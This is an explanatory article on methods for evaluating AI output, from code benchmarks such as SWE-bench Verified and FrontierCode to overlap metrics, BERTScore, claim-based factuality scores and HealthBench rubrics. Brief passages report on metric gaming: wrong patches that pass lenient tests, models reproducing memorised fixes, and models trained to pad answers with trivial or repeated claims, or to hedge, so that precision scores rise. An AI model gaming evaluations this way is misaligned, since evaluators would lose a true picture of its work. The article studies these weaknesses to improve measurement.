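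OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the 500. A model that failed these 82 and solved the rest would score 83.6 per cent, not far above the best score at the time.

Some models could still pass tests that looked nearly impossible, probably because they had seen the solutions in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes from memory. One problem's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not mention, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to the release notes that introduced it. Narrow tests can therefore fail a model that solves the problem independently while passing one that has memorized the original fix.

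The tests can also be too lenient. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a program repeatedly searched for loopholes. It found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests on 28.5 per cent of the sampled problems. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found less evidence of memorised solutions.

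### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

Even a perfect set of tests would only show that a program works. The people who maintain a software project also care whether they can read a change, whether it follows the project's conventions and whether it will cause trouble later. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, assesses whether a maintainer would merge the change (accept it into the project).

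More than 20 maintainers of well-known projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria for FrontierCode, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet for a maintainer to accept it. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0, and any other patch receives the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

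Several of the methods address the faults that OpenAI found. Before the tests run, a language model can adapt them to the names in a patch, so that a good patch isn't rejected over a function name. Task authors also check the criteria with a deliberately wrong solution, which should fail, and a correct but unusual one, which should pass. Lu and colleagues report a false-positive rate 81 per cent lower than SWE-bench Pro's.

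One task was to add a function and use it to print all warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The patch failed a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. An ordinary test of the output could not have caught this, because the output was exactly right.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has larger tasks, 43 per cent more blocking criteria and more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, if a report describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar piece of code, a thorough patch fixes both. The criteria can therefore require things that the description leaves out, which was a fault of the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but they are supposed to cover only what a careful programmer could infer from the instructions and the existing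 code. People may disagree about what a careful programmer could infer.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The new version separates these models much more clearly. This may be partly because of all-or-nothing scoring, which applies to blockers as well as tokens. If a model meets each blocker with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, it meets all of them 60 per cent of the time when there are ten, but only 49 per cent of the time when there are fourteen. Scores could therefore fall even if the model does no worse on individual criteria.

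Whether a maintainer would merge a patch also depends on judgement, and a maintainer of another project might well have accepted the warning function. Cognition kept the original FrontierCode tasks private so that models couldn't train on them, which also makes it harder for outsiders to check how well the criteria reflect what maintainers would do.

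## Word overlap and embedding similarity

Ordinary text, such as a summary or an explanation, can't be tested by running it as a program can, so researchers have mostly scored it by how much it has in common with a reference answer. The oldest metrics count shared words, and later ones compare numerical representations of meaning. Many of these metrics reuse precision, recall and F1.

### Words in place of labelled items

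Token F1 treats the reference answer as a list of words that the model should have written. A word that appears in both texts counts as a true positive, a word only in the model's answer as a false positive, and a word only in the reference as a false negative. Precision is the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of words in the reference that appear in the model's answer.

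Word overlap can score a dangerous answer far above a correct one. If the reference is "the drug is safe for children" and a model answers "the drug is not safe for children", six of the answer's seven words are in the reference, so precision is 6/7, recall is 6/6 and F1 is 0.92. The correct answer "kids can take it without harm" scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

In ordinary classification, each false positive is a mistake about a separate item, but the words of a sentence depend on one another, and one extra word can reverse the meaning of the rest. An extra "not" lowers token F1 by the same amount as an extra "very". Hu and Zhou criticise overlap metrics for giving nouns, verbs and adjectives no more weight than minor words, but giving those classes more weight wouldn't help here, because "not" belongs to none of them.

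### BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR

Token F1 also ignores word order. Other overlap metrics count n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. BLEU, which researchers developed for machine translation, calculates precision separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean, and multiplies it by a brevity penalty (BP):

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the answer's single words that appear in the reference, p₂ is the share of its word pairs, and so on. Each n-gram in the reference can be matched only once, so if the reference contains "the" once, an answer of "the the the the" gets credit for one word. For a whole test set, BLEU adds up the matches in all the answers before dividing, much as micro-F1 pools its counts.

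Because BLEU leaves out recall, a system could score well by writing only the few words most likely to match the reference. The brevity penalty discourages this. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual form, which is 1 if the answer is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the reference's length and c the answer's. Every sequence in "the drug is safe" also appears in the six-word reference, so all four precisions are 1, but the penalty lowers the score to exp(1 − 6/4), or 0.61. Hu and Zhou give the penalty as c/r, which would make the score 0.67.

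ROUGE comes from research on summarisation. In Hu and Zhou's version, ROUGE-n is the F1 score for n-grams, so ROUGE-1 is the same as token F1. Chang, Kim and colleagues describe ROUGE as a measure of recall, and on recall alone "the drug is not safe for children" would score 1.00. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this series has L words, the answer has N and the reference has M, then precision is L/N, recall is L/M, and ROUGE-L is their harmonic mean, 2L / (M + N).

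The BLEU column in this table uses only single words and pairs, because the first answer shares no four-word sequence with the reference and would otherwise score 0. (Programs that apply BLEU to single sentences usually adjust the formula to avoid such zeros.)

| Answer | Correct? | Token F1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the drug is not safe for children | No | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
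| for children the drug is safe | Yes | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| the drug is safe | Incomplete | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| kids can take it without harm | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ROUGE-L ranks the false answer above the correct one that only moves "for children" to the front. Matching longer word sequences catches some changes in meaning that matching single words misses. *FOLBench* (Siddiqi, 2026) lists pairs of sentences that look alike but differ in logic, such as "Everyone loves someone" and "Someone loves everyone". These two sentences have a token F1 of 1.00 and a ROUGE-2 of 0. But a metric that is strict about order also penalises more rewordings that keep the meaning.

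METEOR partly addresses the vocabulary problem. It can match different forms of a word, such as "running" and "run", and its list of synonyms might match "kids" with "children". It also lowers the score when the matched words are scattered. In Hu and Zhou's version, the score is ROUGE-1 × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³), where a chunk is an unbroken run of matches. In the first answer, the word "not" splits the six matched words into two chunks, which lowers the score only from 0.92 to 0.91.

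### Comparing meanings with BERTScore

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives another example of the vocabulary problem. If the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". The paper proposes a metric, also called BERTScore, that matches tokens by similarity instead of requiring them to be identical. A neural network such as BERT turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that depends on the token's meaning and the words around it. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when both point in the same direction.

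BERTScore then matches each token with its most similar token in the other text. Recall is the average of these similarities over the reference's tokens, precision is the average over the answer's tokens, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose the reference is "drug safe", the answer is "medicine harmless today", and the similarities (invented here) are as follows.

| | medicine | harmless | today |
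|---|---|---|---|
| **drug** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **safe** | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Recall is (0.8 + 0.7) / 2, or 0.75. Precision is (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.2) / 3, or 0.57, because "today" has no good match. F1 is 0.65, while token F1 would be 0.

Hu and Zhou describe BERTScore differently. In their version, the evaluator averages each text's token embeddings into one vector and takes the cosine between the two vectors. This is a reasonable measure of similarity, but it has no precision or recall, and implementing their formula would produce different scores from the original metric.

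Raw BERTScores are also hard to interpret because even unrelated texts score highly. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate a baseline b from a million random sentence pairs and rescale each score to (score − b) / (1 − b), the same form as the correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests. With a baseline of 0.82, a raw score of 0.86 becomes 0.22. Rescaling doesn't change how systems rank.

Zhang and colleagues compared metrics with human ratings of 149 translation systems from a 2018 competition. For 16 systems translating German into English, the correlation between the systems' average scores and their human ratings was 0.971 for BLEU and 0.999 for BERTScore's F1. For five systems translating from Turkish, it was 0.657 for BLEU and 0.499 for BERTScore. The German correlations are high, but they are based on averages over many sentences, so errors on single sentences largely cancel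 out. A translation also has to convey the same content as its reference, while an answer to an open-ended question does not.

### Real answers and mismatched answers

Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, tested metrics on open-ended questions. They collected 15,000 questions posted in September 2025 on AskReddit, a forum where people ask things like "What is the least stressful job?" Five models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered each question in under 50 words. The study excluded every question that any model refused, which left 11,528. The reference answers were people's direct replies to each question on the forum, with a median of 14 replies.

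They checked whether each metric scored real answers higher than mismatched ones, made by pairing each question with a model's answer to a different question. They also checked how far each metric separated the five models. For both, they used Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. If one model scores 0.05 higher than another on average, and the differences on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.10, d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With 11,528 questions, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so the size of the difference is more informative.

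The cosine similarity in this table compares one vector for each whole text, so it is closer to Hu and Zhou's description than to BERTScore itself. Scores are percentages, and the last two columns give the largest d between any two models.

| Metric | Range of the five models' averages | Mismatched answers | Largest d | Largest d, length controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 28.6 to 29.2 | 4.7 | below 0.1 | (not given) |
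| BERTScore precision | 84.8 to 86.7 | 83.5 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| BERTScore F1 | 85.3 to 86.6 | 84.3 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| ROUGE-L | 16.7 to 21.8 | 12.3 | 0.40 | (not given) |

Cosine similarity separates real from mismatched answers very well (d is about 2) but gives the five models almost the same score. BERTScore precision is worse at separating real from mismatched answers (d is about 0.8) but seems much better at telling the models apart. A researcher who reported only a BERTScore F1 of 86 per cent might think the answers were close to what people had written, but answers to the wrong questions score 84 per cent.

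BERTScore precision ranked the models almost exactly from the shortest answers to the longest. The top model, Qwen2.5 7B, averaged 12 words, and the bottom model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 33. In a short answer, every word has a good chance of matching something in one of the replies. To control for this, Krishnappa and colleagues fitted a single line to all five models' answers, predicting score from word count, and compared the models on the residuals. The largest difference between two models fell from d = 0.63 to d = 0.09. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.63 means the higher-scoring model wins on about 74 per cent of questions, and a d of 0.09 means it wins on about 54 per cent.

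The correction may remove too much, since people on such a forum might actually prefer short answers. It is also unclear how large a difference a good metric should have found. The five models are similar in size, and Krishnappa and colleagues had no human ratings to establish which was best. Three language models used as graders also gave the five similar scores for how well they reflected the replies, with a d of at most 0.16. So RECOM is good evidence that BERTScore ranked the models mostly by answer length, but weaker evidence that cosine similarity would miss a real difference in quality.

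Telling real answers from mismatched ones is also a fairly easy test. A metric could pass it and still give a high score to "The drug is not safe for children" because that answer is on topic. Siddiqi argues that embedding metrics, like overlap metrics, fail to detect negation and swapped roles, but gives no metric scores for the example pairs.

### From overlap back to "accuracy"

Choosing a cut-off turns an overlap score into a right-or-wrong verdict. *When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?*, by Ghoshal and Al-Bustami (2026), does this for ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The paper counts a model's argument as correct if its highest ROUGE-1 score against the human reference arguments is at least 0.27, and reports 75 per cent accuracy for GPT-4o mini by this measure.

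Two 100-word arguments with a ROUGE-1 of 0.27 share 27 words, which can include "the", "of" and "people", and the arguments could even take opposite sides. A persuasive argument that none of the human writers thought of could easily score below 0.27 and count as wrong. The RECOM models' average ROUGE-1 scores were between 0.22 and 0.25, so a typical answer there would also count as wrong under this rule.

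The reported accuracy also depends on the cut-off. If five answers score 0.22, 0.26, 0.28, 0.30 and 0.35, accuracy is 80 per cent with a cut-off of 0.25, 60 per cent with 0.27 and 40 per cent with 0.30. Ghoshal and Al-Bustami's final figures average two groups of 20 prompts, so an accuracy of 75 per cent would have a 95 per cent interval of about 62 to 88 per cent even without this problem. They acknowledge that ROUGE may miss equivalent meaning and the quality of an argument, and recommend also reporting a semantic metric such as BERTScore.

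Changing the metric doesn't remove the need for a cut-off. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) describes one for BERTScore, where an answer counts as positive if its score reaches a chosen threshold. Cut-offs are easier to defend for short names. In another part of their study, Ghoshal and Al-Bustami accept the name of an event or place if the answer contains 60 per cent of the reference name, which allows for a missing middle name or year.

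### Using ROUGE to label hallucinations

Cut-offs also affect research on hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by a model. Many detectors work without the correct answer. One uses perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probabilities to the words it wrote. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are false, and they often label an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score against the reference is below 0.3.

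This rule penalises full-sentence answers when the reference answer is short. If the reference is "Neil Armstrong", the answer "The first person to walk on the Moon was Neil Armstrong in 1969" has 13 words and a ROUGE-L of 2 × 2 / (2 + 13), or 0.27, so it counts as a hallucination. Any answer more than about 5.7 times as long as the reference fails, even if it contains the reference word for word.

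*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared these labels with human judgement on 200 answers by a Mistral model to questions people had typed into Google. Only 40 per cent of the answers ROUGE labelled as hallucinations were wrong according to the human raters, though ROUGE caught 96 per cent of the wrong answers. GPT-4o mini, used as a grader, caught the same share with a precision of 74 per cent. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and GPT-4o mini disagreed, so ROUGE probably does better on ordinary samples. Across three full datasets, ROUGE's precision was 63 to 73 per cent when measured against GPT-4o mini's labels. BLEU and the embedding-based BERTScore had lower precision than ROUGE for both models tested.

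Faulty labels can make a detector look better than it is. The study measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucination higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, where 0.5 is chance. In the worst case, the perplexity detector's AUROC fell from 0.852 with ROUGE labels to 0.584 with GPT-4o mini's labels. The paper reports this as a 45.9 per cent drop, dividing the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31 per cent, and the detector's margin above chance shrank by about three quarters.

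The likely reason is that ROUGE labels and many detectors' scores both vary with answer length. Scores from Eigenscore, a detector that compares the model's internal states across several answers, correlated with answer length at 0.83 for one model and 0.89 for the other. When the researchers repeated sentences in the answers without adding information, AUROC on the Google questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

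ROUGE labels don't always raise detectors' scores. For the Llama model in the study, three of the six detectors had slightly or moderately higher average scores with GPT-4o mini's labels. Length also helps identify wrong answers, which tended to be longer. With GPT-4o mini's labels, the average length of several answers gave an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.75 and 0.69 for Eigenscore. Showing the models five examples of concise answers usually brought the two sets of labels closer together, partly because the answers then looked more like the references.

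### The case for cheap, repeatable metrics

Overlap metrics take very little compute and always give the same score for the same texts and settings. They can also match human judgments better than the examples so far suggest, especially when the task is to choose the better of two answers.

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues used 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with two models' answers and a user's preference between them. For each prompt, they picked the answer with the higher BLEU score against reference answers written by other language models. With five references, this matched the user's preference 74.2 per cent of the time. A reward model with 27 billion parameters, trained on human preferences to score answers, reached about 76 to 78 per cent (the paper gives both figures), and always picking the longer answer reached 65.1 per cent. On a scale where random guessing scores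 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, BLEU scores 0.48 and answer length 0.30.

One of their examples suggests why this works. A user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and English. BLEU gave a higher score to the answer that shared the figure 6.1 and the two language headings with the reference, so in this case the matching words contained the facts and reflected the format. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can be written differently.

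Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. It was above 72 per cent with a single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 60.9 per cent with one from a very small model, which is worse than picking the longer answer. BLEU therefore saves work mainly for people who already have good references. Choosing the better of two answers is also easier than deciding whether either is correct, so these results don't support measuring accuracy by counting answers above a cut-off score as correct.

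Chang, Kim and colleagues also used BLEU as the reward in training. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on four instruction-following tests rose from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 when they used a reward model instead of BLEU. The model improved even though a BLEU reward might be expected to teach it only to copy phrases.

Simple measures can also be useful after calibration, which means learning from examples how their scores correspond to human ratings. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (Jangra and de Wynter, 2026) tested 32 metrics on texts in ten languages that models had rewritten in another writer's style. It scored each metric by how well it predicted human ratings, with 0 for always guessing the average rating and 1 for matching the accuracy of one human rater. For example, if guessing the average is off by 1.0 point, a human rater by 0.4 and a metric by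 0.74, the metric scores (1.0 − 0.74) / (1.0 − 0.4), or 0.43.

After calibration, an embedding measure and a simple measure of copied text tied for the best single-metric score on style, ahead of every language model used as a judge. Before calibration, their correlations with the human style ratings were only 0.07 and 0.03, partly because high scores meant good style in some languages and bad style in others. Combining all the metrics raised the score to 0.78. But calibration requires human ratings for each language and each quality, so using these metrics saves much less human effort. The study used string measures such as edit distance rather than BLEU or ROUGE.

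A small model trained to score text also gives repeatable results. In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained several on ratings by GPT-4.1 and tested them on 8,617 texts that people had rated from 1 to 5. The best was off by 0.78 points on average and cost 3 cents per thousand texts, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was off by 1.01 and cost 35 cents. Gemini was more accurate on summaries, with an average error of 0.91 against 1.09. The human ratings averaged 4.33, so a scorer that gave every text the same mark might also have a fairly small error, which is why Jangra and de Wynter measure improvement over that baseline. Because the small models were trained on GPT-4.1's ratings, they probably reproduce some of its biases and mistakes consistently.

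## Splitting long answers into claims or criteria

A single score for a 300-word answer doesn't show which parts are right, so researchers often break the grading into many yes-or-no questions. They may split the answer into claims, short statements that a grader can check one at a time. Or they may write a rubric, a list of criteria, and check whether the answer meets each one. Both methods turn free text into counts, so researchers can again calculate precision and similar scores.

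### FActScore

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on biographies, which consist mostly of facts that people can look up. The procedure had four steps.

1. They asked three systems for a biography of each of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, and set aside replies that declined to answer.
2. A language model split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and human annotators corrected the list.
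3. Other annotators compared each fact with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant.
4. The score for a biography was the number of supported facts divided by the number of all facts. A system's FActScore is the average over its biographies.

The score is the fraction of claims that are supported, which is precision with claims in place of flagged items. The sentence "She was born in Lyon in 1950 and studied law" contains three claims, so if only the year is wrong, it scores 2/3. About 40 per cent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so neither label would have fitted the whole sentence.

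| System | Facts per biography | FActScore | Precision without irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 42.5% | about 49% |
| ChatGPT (2023) | 34.7 | 58.3% | about 65% |
| PerplexityAI, with web search | 40.8 | 71.5% | about 85% |

The last column is recalculated from the published shares of each label. FActScore keeps irrelevant facts in the denominator, which lowers PerplexityAI's score the most because the system often copied search results that had little to do with the person.

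The method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues think biographies and Wikipedia meet these assumptions well enough, but they don't recommend the method for debatable or nuanced text.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version that finds relevant Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each fact is true. Its best variants came within 2 percentage points of the human scores, but errors on single facts can cancel out in those totals. ChatGPT checked single facts more accurately than a small Llama model, but it accepted too many false ones and gave InstructGPT a score of 47.6 per cent, when the true score was 42.5. The Llama checker made more mistakes in both directions, yet its score of 41.1 per cent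 was closer.

### SAFE and F1@K

FActScore doesn't reward a system for saying more. In a second test, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, although GPT-4's biographies contained 61 facts on average and ChatGPT's only 37. A system could raise its score by writing just the two or three facts it was most likely to get right.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, comes with a metric that also counts how much an answer says. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, describe its steps. A language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone (replacing "he" with a name, for instance) and drops those that are irrelevant to the question. It then checks the rest against Google results. If N is the number of claims, S the number of supported ones and K the number of supported claims that a full answer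 should contain, then

- precision P = S / N
- recall at K, R = S / K, capped at 1
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if no claim is supported.

Suppose answer A makes 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and answer B makes 40, 34 of them supported.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Recall at K = 30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| F1@30 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Recall at K = 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
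| F1@8 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Which answer scores higher depends on K. When S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (N + K), so answer A's score is 18 / (10 + K). A scores higher for every K up to 9, and B scores higher from 10 upwards.

Published scores change just as much with K. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in the comparison, 92.8 per cent, but scored only 73.5 at K = 64 because it wrote less. *FactAlign* (2024) uses K = 100, so its scores are not comparable with either set.

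### Recall without a list of facts

Ordinary recall needs a list of everything the answer should contain, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it infeasible to define one for long, open-ended text. Listing the facts is laborious, and it's also unclear how many to include, since someone who asks about Mary I of England may want five facts or five hundred.

K replaces the missing list with a number, so any K supported claims count as a complete answer. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I that has high factual precision but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen after being excluded from it. Its recall would be perfect despite this omission if K were low enough.

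Song and colleagues set K separately for each type of question, as the median number of claims in the tested models' answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which still uses their metric with GPT-5 as the checker, sets K to the median number of supported claims. Both rules adapt K to the kind of text, but they also make a model's score depend on which other models are tested. Suppose five models typically make 10, 12, 15, 30 and 40 supported claims, so K is 15. If a model that makes 35 replaces the one that makes 12, K rises to 30, and the score of the same 15-claim answer, with every claim supported, drops from 1.00 to 0.67.

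Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that the behaviour of models can't show how many facts a good answer needs. Their system instead builds a list of facts from documents it retrieves about the question, and a language model rates each fact's relevance and its importance to the topic. Weighted recall is the share of the total importance that the answer covers. If three facts have weights of 1.00, 0.75 and 0.25, an answer with the first two has a weighted recall of 0.88 and one with the first and third has 0.63, while unweighted recall is 0.67 for both.

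This deals with the Mary I problem if the list is good. On the same 183 people that FActScore used, six models had a recall of only 3 to 11 per cent, but their precision was also only 6 to 14 per cent. These models were not the ones tested in FActScore, but they probably weren't so much less accurate than InstructGPT. More likely, the retrieved passages lacked many true facts, in which case the list used to measure recall was probably incomplete too.

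Matching an answer to such a list is also difficult. *LongRecall* (2025) points out that several claims together may express one reference fact, so any combination of claims could be a match. Twenty claims have more than a million combinations.

### Where to cut

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) applied several splitting methods to the same biographies and got different FActScores. Some of the claims were absurd, such as "Rights are civil", which came from a mention of "civil rights".

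Song and colleagues found similar faults in SAFE's claims. From a description of Longwood House, SAFE extracted separate claims that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world, so one phrase counts several times. SAFE also extracted the trivial claim "3.2 is a number" and statements of opinion, which can't be verified.

Song and colleagues' metric, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and uses the neighbouring sentences as context. Human raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons. VeriScore extracted 2.08 claims per sentence from biographies but 0.03 from short stories. A typical story in the test had 34 sentences, so its score would depend on about one claim.

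Splitting an answer into smaller claims makes it easier to find which part is wrong, but the claims lose context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates this with a sentence that gives France's population as 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. One older method extracts "France has population of 64.5 million" as a separate claim, without the year or the exclusion. VeriScore keeps everything in one claim, so a wrong year makes the whole claim unsupported. TriQua stores a core claim with two qualifiers and scores the three separately, so if only the year is wrong, the sentence scores 2/3.

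On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from the human FActScores by 7.9 to 8.5 points on average, depending on the checking model, compared with 8.7 to 9.0 for VeriScore. The gain is small, and the comparison favours TriQua because the human scores also count small units. Partial credit isn't always right. If the sentence had given 64.5 million as the population in 1800, it would be false, and a score of 2/3 would be too high.

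Current models can split factual text without distorting it much. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the original, 13 needed more context, and the extraction missed three claims. But faithful splitting doesn't guarantee better verdicts. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved verdicts when each piece had its own matching evidence and a reliable label. With general evidence or unreliable labels, splitting made no difference or made verdicts worse.

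### Easy claims and misleading combinations

A model can inflate its precision with claims that are certain to be true. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note that a biography of Joe Biden that repeated "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive statements could exceed 80 per cent precision while conveying almost no information. Recall at K does not correct for repetition if the splitter counts each repeated statement as a separate claim.

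Their remedy is to filter the claims after splitting and before checking. The filter removes claims that follow from other claims, and gives priority to those that would be surprising given only the obvious facts, such as that the subject is a person. Each claim has a weight of −log P, where P is its probability given those facts, so a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 0.01 and a probability of 0.01 gives a weight of 4.6. The filter also stops a model from raising its score by hedging. Listing "the coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails" as separate claims would normally guarantee a score of 50 per cent, but the filter reduces this to 0.

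Checking claims one at a time cannot detect a false impression created by combining them. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and had a language model retell the events in the wrong order. In one example, a man is violent, his partner leaves him, and she then goes out with someone else. If the outing comes first, it seems to have provoked the violence, even though each event did happen.

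AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance, measured how well graders told the true summaries from the reordered ones. FActScore with GPT-4o mini as the checker scored 0.50. The same model scored 0.64 when it judged the whole text at once, the best result of any existing method in the test. Splitting the text into claims had removed the order of events, which the grader needed. The paper's own method also checks that order and did better than the other claim-based methods, but a text can mislead in other ways too.

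Checking claims one by one can also miss omissions. "The treatment halved deaths in the trial" may be true, but readers will misjudge it if the answer leaves out that the trial had 12 patients. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) observes that when a text loses its caveats or counterevidence, the remaining facts can mislead even if there are many of them. *JANUS* (2026) makes the same point about selection and emphasis. In the terms of *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, splitting can preserve a text's truth but not what it implies.

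### Checking the claims in research reports

Claims in a biography are easier to look up than those in the long research reports that models now write. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can check such reports by giving PhD-level specialists reports on questions from their own fields. The reports included 143 claims with known answers, 120 of which contained a deliberate error. The specialists judged only 60.8 per cent of these 143 claims correctly, whereas calling every claim unsupported would have scored 84 per cent. Only 23 of the claims were genuine, so at least 33 of the specialists' 56 mistakes were on planted errors.

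The specialists did much better as auditors. When an automatic checker disagreed with a label, they compared the checker's evidence with the existing reasons for the label and decided whether to change it. After three rounds with progressively stronger checkers, 90.9 per cent of the labels on the test claims were correct.

The study then compared automatic checkers on 621 claims.

| Checker | Underlying model | Accuracy | Share of supported claims recognised |
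|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | 37.0% |
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 40.6% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88.2% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% |

At these rates, SAFE would give an error-free report a precision of about 41 per cent. SAFE looks for a short passage that confirms the claim and often returns "unsupported" when it finds none. DeepFact-Eval reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions, which costs $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1. Its measured lead may be somewhat too large, because both versions in the table were among the checkers that helped revise the labels.

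A claim is often labelled "unsupported" just because a search found nothing. Song and colleagues' annotators read the search results for 320 claims and found 55 per cent supported, 3 per cent contradicted and 42 per cent inconclusive, but VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) separates "wrong" from "unknown", and saves effort by checking only a report's core claims.

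### HealthBench

Claim checking starts from the claims in an answer, so it has trouble detecting what the answer should have included. A rubric can catch these omissions because it starts from a list of what a good answer should contain. HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own physician-written criteria for a good reply.

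Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, quote one worth +7 for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and one worth −8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose. The conversations they used had a median of 12 criteria, and about 30 per cent of all criteria described content to avoid. A language model decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, including negative ones, divided by the highest possible total. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) uses this formula for reviews of clinical evidence but sets negative results to 0.

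Here is an invented rubric for a parent who asks whether to give a child with a cold some leftover antibiotics.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that antibiotics don't treat viral infections | +7 | Met | Met |
| Lists warning signs that require a doctor | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Asks how old the child is | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests a dose of the antibiotics "just in case" | −8 | Not met | Met |
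| **Score** | | 7/15 = 0.47 | (15 − 8)/15 = 0.47 |

Reply A is short but safe, while reply B is thorough and gives bad advice. They receive the same score.

Arora and colleagues checked HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, by comparing its verdicts with those of physicians. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at a macro-F1 of 0.707, and physicians agreed with one another at 0.681. GPT-4.1 can therefore stand in for a physician about as well as another physician can, but neither figure is high, so some verdicts depend on who is grading.

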